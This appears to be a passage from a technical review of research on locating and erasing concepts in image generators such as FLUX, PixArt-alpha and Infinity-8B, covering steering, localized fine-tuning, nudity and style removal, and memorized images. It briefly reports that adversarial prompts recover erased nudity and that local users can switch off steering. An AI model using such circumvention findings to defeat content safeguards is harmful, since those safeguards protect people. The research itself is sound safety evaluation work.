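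In a separate comparison on the same blocks, steering after self-attention reduced the discrepancy to 0.085, while steering after cross-attention reduced it only to 0.365. This is better evidence of where the model determines gender than probe accuracy, which shows only where gender is easy to read off. Zaleska and colleagues suggest that self-attention turns chance features of the initial noise, such as a hint of long hair in one place and lipstick in another, into one consistent person.

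There is less evidence for transformers. In SANA, the team probed only the self-attention layers and steered the best six of 20. In the sample images shown, the background changed less than when they steered every layer. In FLUX, where attention is joint, steering the image side of ten selected blocks raised the share of women from 61% to 98% or, in the other direction, the share of men from 39% to 95%. These results show that steering a subset of a transformer's layers is enough to control a choice the prompt leaves open, but they don't show that self-attention is the best place to steer.

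When prompt intervention gives blocks "a character" instead of "the Batman", the model still has to choose a character to draw, and a dark rooftop elsewhere in the prompt might make it draw Batman anyway. The score for the top K blocks then partly reflects what the model draws by default.

### The missing comparison with random blocks

Zaleska and colleagues also compared their chosen layers with random ones. They took 100 images that SD-XL had generated for "a photo of the USA president" and tried to steer them toward Barack Obama.

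| Self-attention layers steered | Images showing Obama | Similarity to the original image |
|---|---|---|
| 20 with the best probes | 83% | 0.893 |
| 20 random | 51% | 0.932 |
| All 70 | 91% | 0.779 |

Selecting layers helps, but random layers achieve more than half the success rate of the selected ones. Some of that 51% may be images that would have shown Obama anyway, since he is one of three presidents the model often draws for this prompt.

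Zarei and colleagues compare the top K blocks with the unmodified and fully neutral images in their CLIP plots, but they report no comparison with K random blocks or the K lowest-ranked ones. It is therefore unclear how much of the 80% result for artists is due to the ranking. The ranking would be very informative if withholding the artist's name from four random blocks removed 20% of the styles. At 60%, much of the effect would come from withholding the name from any four blocks, and the style would be less concentrated than it seems.

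The team searched over windows of six blocks, but the paper reports only the best window's scores. The average over all windows would have given part of the answer by showing what six neighboring blocks typically do.

### Smaller units than a block

A block in FLUX performs many operations, and most of them may be unrelated to a given concept. *DifFRACT* examines smaller units by training substitute networks, called transcoders, to imitate the feed-forward layers in the double-stream blocks. Each transcoder breaks a layer's output into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. An experimenter can suppress one feature without intervening on the rest of the block.

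One experiment used prompts about reflections, such as a castle in a calm pond. Suppressing one reflection feature in block 11 removed or clearly weakened the reflection in 44 of 85 images. Suppressing two other features in the same block equally strongly changed none of the 85. A ranking of whole blocks would give block 11 one score for all three features.

Different blocks can also hold different parts of a concept. In *DifFRACT*, a feature for watercolor style in block 11 draws on five earlier ones: a text feature for pastel colors in block 6, one for haze and smoke in block 7, and three image features in blocks 8 to 10, including one for clouds and steam and one for bright multicolored objects. Steering all five together made a picture of a cat look more or less like a watercolor without changing the cat, though the paper presents this as an illustration and doesn't measure it. If Van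 Gogh's style is built similarly, each of the 12 blocks it needs in PixArt-alpha may contribute a different ingredient, such as color or brushwork, rather than the same information.

Studying features takes much more compute than studying blocks. Computing one graph of how earlier features feed into a later one takes about 40 minutes on an H100 GPU, and that graph explains a single feature at a single denoising step. The block ranking includes FLUX's 38 single-stream blocks, which make up two-thirds of the network, but the transcoders cover none of them.

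## Fine-tuning only the located blocks to add a subject or remove a concept

A ranking of blocks is useful in practice if retraining only the top-K blocks works as well as retraining the whole network. Zarei and colleagues tested this on PixArt-alpha by adding a new subject to the model and, separately, removing an artist's style.

### Adding a subject

Personalization starts from three to five photographs of one subject, such as a particular dog. The team used DreamBooth, which captions every photograph "a [V] dog", where [V] is a token reserved for the new subject, and briefly trains the model on the captioned photographs. Including the word "dog" lets the model use its existing representation of dogs, so it only has to learn what distinguishes this one. Afterwards, a prompt such as "a [V] dog in origami style" should produce the same dog in that style.

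The model has never seen the subject, so its blocks can't be ranked using the subject's own name. Zarei and colleagues instead ranked them using the subject's class, "dog". They trained only the top nine of PixArt-alpha's 28 blocks and compared the result with training all 28.

They used three measures. Prompt alignment is the CLIP score between an image and its prompt. The identity score, also based on CLIP, shows whether related subjects, such as a husky or a golden retriever, still look like themselves after training. The third measure, FID, compares 10,000 generated images with real ones from COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs. An image-recognition network turns each picture into a vector, and FID compares the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the real and generated vectors:

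$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_r - \mu_g\|^2 + \text{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

A rise in FID after training usually means that ordinary images have become worse or less varied. Because FID is computed over whole sets of images, it can miss damage to images of a single breed or in a single painter's style.

Training nine blocks scored better than training all 28 on all three measures, and took less time and memory. But as the paper describes them, none of the measures compares the new images with the photographs of the subject. A model that had learned nothing about the dog would still follow the rest of the prompt, draw huskies correctly and keep its original FID. The scores therefore show that localized training does less damage to what the model could already do, but the evidence that it learns the subject equally well is sample images.

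### Removing a concept

For unlearning, the team followed Concept Ablation, a method that Kumari and colleagues developed in 2023 for Stable Diffusion. It pairs a target prompt $c^*$, such as "a photo of the Batman running", with a neutral prompt $c$, "a photo of a character running". After training, the model should respond to the first prompt as the original model responds to the second. Formally, training should minimize the divergence between the two distributions of images:

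$$\min_\theta D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(x_{0:T} \mid c)\,\|\,p_\theta(x_{0:T} \mid c^*)\big)$$

Here $p$ is the original model, $p_\theta$ is the model in training, and $x_{0:T}$ is the full sequence of images from noise to finished picture. In practice, the original model first generates an image $x$ from the neutral prompt. The model in training then learns from this image with the usual noise-prediction loss, but it reads the target prompt:

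$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon - \hat\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c^*, t)\|^2$$

The picture shows some character running, but the caption is deliberately wrong and says that it is Batman. After training on many such examples, the model treats "the Batman" as another way to say "a character".

Zarei and colleagues applied this loss to the 30 artists whose styles PixArt-alpha reproduces best by CSD score, with "a painting" as the neutral phrase. For each artist, they compared updating five of the 28 blocks with updating all of them. After 200 training steps, the two versions had removed the styles about equally well. The localized version did less harm to related styles, stayed closer to the neutral prompts and had a better FID. It trained 15 to 20% faster and used about 30% less memory.

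These savings are modest for a method that leaves 82% of the blocks unchanged. Every training step still runs the image through all 28 blocks and sends gradients back at least as far as the earliest block being trained. Freezing a block mainly saves the gradients for its weights and the two running averages per weight that the AdamW optimizer keeps in memory.

Retraining five blocks may be enough to suppress a style that enters through more of them, so its success doesn't confirm that each style is located in those five. In the intervention tests, Van Gogh's style disappeared only when his name was withheld from about 12 blocks. Retraining is a stronger intervention than withholding a name, because a retrained block can add something to the image that counteracts the style, even if other blocks still introduce it.

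### Would any five blocks do?

Full fine-tuning is the only baseline in both experiments. Because it changes more weights, it has more opportunity to damage unrelated images, whichever blocks the ranking selects. The paper lists only one learning rate for each task. If both versions used the same rate, full fine-tuning probably moved the network further from its original state at every step. Training five random blocks, or the five lowest-ranked ones, would show how much of the benefit comes from the ranking. The fairest comparison would stop training each version once it had removed the same amount of the style, then measure the damage to unrelated images.

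This control matters because *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that the layers where causal tracing located a fact in a language model were not reliably the best ones to edit to change that fact. Zarei and colleagues use a different signal and a different kind of model, so the result doesn't carry over directly. But it shows that a method can correctly identify layers that matter during normal operation and still be a poor guide to which weights to retrain.

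Zarei and colleagues ranked blocks for nudity and violence, the content developers may most want to remove, but report no unlearning results for either. They also report none for FLUX, where a retrained block may affect how later blocks process the prompt.

### Selecting by layer in an autoregressive model

*Localizing Concepts in Visual Autoregressive Models* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the approach to a different type of image generator and includes some of the missing controls. Its main test model, Infinity-8B, builds an image at ten scales, starting with a very coarse grid and adding finer detail at each scale, instead of removing noise. At each scale, it predicts all grid positions at once and receives the prompt through cross-attention.

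The LoCo method scores each combination of layer, scale and grid position by how much information it takes from the concept's words. The score multiplies attention weights by values and leaves out the output projection, as in the simpler version that Zarei later recommended. LoCo then trains only the top 5% of combinations, using LoRA adapters, which are small matrices added to a layer whose original weights stay fixed.

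To test nudity removal, Jiang and colleagues generated images from 4,703 prompts in I2P, a benchmark of prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images. They counted exposed body parts in these images with NudeNet, an automatic detector. They measured FID and CLIP score (multiplied by 100) on images generated from ordinary COCO captions.

| Training restricted by | Nudity detections | FID | CLIP score |
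|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no training | 211 | 29.32 | 31.40 |
| No restriction (full fine-tuning) | 82 | 30.14 | 30.98 |
| Layer | 96 | 33.21 | 28.16 |
| Scale | 159 | 48.24 | 26.85 |
| Layer and scale | 87 | 31.87 | 30.04 |
| Layer, scale and position | 75 | 29.90 | 31.12 |

Adapters restricted only by layer removed less nudity than full fine-tuning and did more damage to ordinary images. This suggests that training fewer layers is not enough to protect the rest of the model. A layer in Infinity-8B uses the same weights at every scale and position, so an adapter that acts throughout the layer also changes the background and fine detail. Jiang and colleagues report that 94.7% of the nudity signal they intercept lies in the first two scales, which set the overall layout. An adapter restricted to the relevant scales and positions can act on that signal without acting on the rest of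 the process.

LoCo has a small advantage over full fine-tuning (75 detections against 82), but some of it may come from a difference in the loss. The paper gives identical figures for full fine-tuning and for S-VARE, an earlier erasure method. LoCo uses S-VARE's loss with an added term that preserves ten unrelated concepts.

Jiang and colleagues also ran the comparison with random locations, using 500 prompts from their own dataset. The unmodified Infinity model had a CLIP score of 0.284 for the target concept and 0.312 for the background.

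| Positions changed | Target CLIP score | Background CLIP score |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest-ranked 5% | 0.282 | 0.311 |
| Random 5% | 0.252 | 0.264 |
| Highest-ranked 5% | 0.185 | 0.311 |

Random positions achieved about a third of the reduction in the target score and clearly damaged the background, so the ranking is informative for this model. It is unclear from the description whether this experiment retrained the positions or only gave them a neutral prompt, so it may not answer the question about fine-tuning. The two interventions gave quite different results in a separate test of nudity removal. Swapping the prompt left 55 detections but raised FID to 52.42, whereas fine-tuning left 75 with an FID of 29.90.

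A diffusion transformer has denoising steps instead of scales, and it too uses the same weights at every step and image position. Zarei and colleagues average their score over both. Nobody has yet shown whether adapters that act only at certain steps and positions would also help a diffusion transformer. Limiting them to certain steps seems worth trying, since Konovalova and colleagues found that the first two of FLUX.1 schnell's four steps largely determine whether Snoopy appears. Layer-only training performed worse than full fine-tuning in LoCo, while Zarei and colleagues found block-only training better in PixArt-alpha, so the architectures may differ in this respect.

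### Editing FLUX through its text encoder

Other researchers have removed concepts from FLUX without first ranking its blocks. In *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*, Lee, Kim and Hwang (2026) changed only the CLIP text encoder. Their method, HiRM, trains the encoder's first block, where causal tracing had located visual attributes. The training target, however, is set for the output of the last block. In one version, training pushes the final vectors for prompts about nudity toward random directions.

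Lee and colleagues arrived at this separation after a failed attempt. When they pushed the first block's own output toward random vectors, nudity in Stable Diffusion fell from 24.81% to 0.75% of images on a subset of I2P, but the CLIP score on ordinary captions dropped from 0.310 to 0.187, apparently because the first block holds features that many concepts share. Although the first block was a good place to change weights, the concept to remove was better specified elsewhere.

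The encoder was trained once and then used in FLUX.1-dev without further training. The table gives the share of images generated from I2P prompts in which NudeNet detected nudity.

| Change to the CLIP encoder | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | FLUX.1-dev |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.80% | 4.49% |
| Diff-QuickFix | 2.02% | 4.44% |
| HiRM, random directions | 0.96% | 3.23% |

Diff-QuickFix, the one-matrix edit to the same encoder, had almost no effect in FLUX, and HiRM removed only about a quarter of the nudity. FLUX still receives the unedited prompt through T5. HiRM works better as an addition to other methods. Adding it to EraseAnything, which retrains part of FLUX, lowered the nudity rate from 2.64% to 1.57%.

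### Changing the text stream inside FLUX

*EraseAnything++* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) extends EraseAnything with a new way to balance removing a concept against preserving unrelated ones. It trains LoRA adapters on the matrices that produce the text tokens' queries and keys in FLUX's double-stream blocks. One loss, $\mathcal{L}_e$, drives the model's output away from the concept and reduces attention to the concept's words. The other, $\mathcal{L}_p$, penalizes changes to unrelated concepts. The training loss is $\mathcal{L}_e + \lambda\mathcal{L}_p$, and $\lambda$ increases whenever damage to unrelated concepts grows faster than a set tolerance allows.

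On I2P, this reduced nudity detections in FLUX.1-dev from 605 to 182, while FID rose only from 21.32 to 21.67. It also worked fairly well on 200 artists, half to remove and half to keep. The average CLIP score was 20.7 for the removed styles and 27.3 for the others. It was much weaker against prompts designed to recover nudity, which still succeeded in 23 to 86% of cases, depending on the attack.

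In the same experiments on FLUX, Concept Ablation, the method behind Zarei and colleagues' unlearning test, left 390 of the 605 detections in the version with the same noise-based loss. Lee and colleagues did much better with Concept Ablation, lowering their nudity rate from 4.49% to 1.83%, the lowest of any single method they tried on FLUX. The two teams count nudity differently, and each had to adapt a method written for a UNet, so its performance on FLUX evidently depends a great deal on the implementation. Restricting it to the top-ranked blocks would be another implementation choice that could affect the result.

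SHIFT, by Konovalova and colleagues, steers the model during generation without changing its weights. For nudity, the team ran 135 pairs of prompts that differ only in the word "nudity" and averaged the differences between their text vectors after each double-stream block. During generation, SHIFT subtracts this direction from the text vectors after each of the 19 blocks and also adjusts the pooled vector. Nudity detections fell from 612 to 105 in FLUX.1 schnell, where FID hardly changed (31.63 to 31.91), and from 605 to 152 in FLUX.1-dev. This reduction is larger than EraseAnything++ achieved, but anyone who runs the model on their own computer can switch the steering off.

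In SHIFT, Konovalova and colleagues also trained a linear classifier after each double-stream block to tell from the text vectors whether the prompt contained a concept. At the first denoising step, the classifiers for Snoopy separated the prompts perfectly after each of the 19 blocks, though with only 16 test examples per block. For seven kinds of inappropriate content, the average score was about 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The name of a concept thus remains available throughout this part of the network, including in blocks that may make little use of it. This helps explain why steering every block works, but it doesn't show which blocks affect the picture most.

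None of these methods selects FLUX blocks separately for each concept. A direct test of localization would be to train EraseAnything++'s adapters in only the top-ranked double-stream blocks, then compare the result with training them in all 19 and in a random subset of the same size as the top-ranked set.

### When the target is a single image

Localization has had more serious problems with memorized images. A memorized image is a specific training picture that the model reproduces almost pixel for pixel, whereas a concept, such as a style or a type of object, covers countless possible pictures, most of which don't exist yet. Removing a memorized photograph of a car should leave the model able to draw cars, while removing the concept "car" is meant to stop it from drawing them.

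In *Finding Dori*, Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2026) examined two methods that identify the weights supposedly responsible for a memorized image and delete them. NeMo deletes neurons in the cross-attention layers, and Wanda deletes individual weights in the feed-forward layers. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the original captions reproduced 98% of the memorized images before pruning, 20% after pruning with NeMo, and none after pruning with Wanda. But the pruned models could still reproduce most of the images from other inputs, so the pruning had broken the link between caption and image without removing the image from the model.

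The two methods also located the responsible weights in different sets of layers, NeMo in four of the seven it examined and Wanda in all seven. Even for one image and one method, the selected weights changed with the input that produced the image. Retraining all the weights removed nearly all the memorized images without harming general image quality, but training only LoRA adapters failed.

These results come from UNets and from exact copies, so they don't show that artists' styles are equally scattered in a diffusion transformer. A style may be easier to suppress, because the model only has to stop following a pattern, or harder, because many different prompts can produce it. Zarei and colleagues' unlearning test doesn't show which is true, because it measures the style only in images from prompts that name the artist. It would miss a failure like Diff-QuickFix's with "Starry Night".
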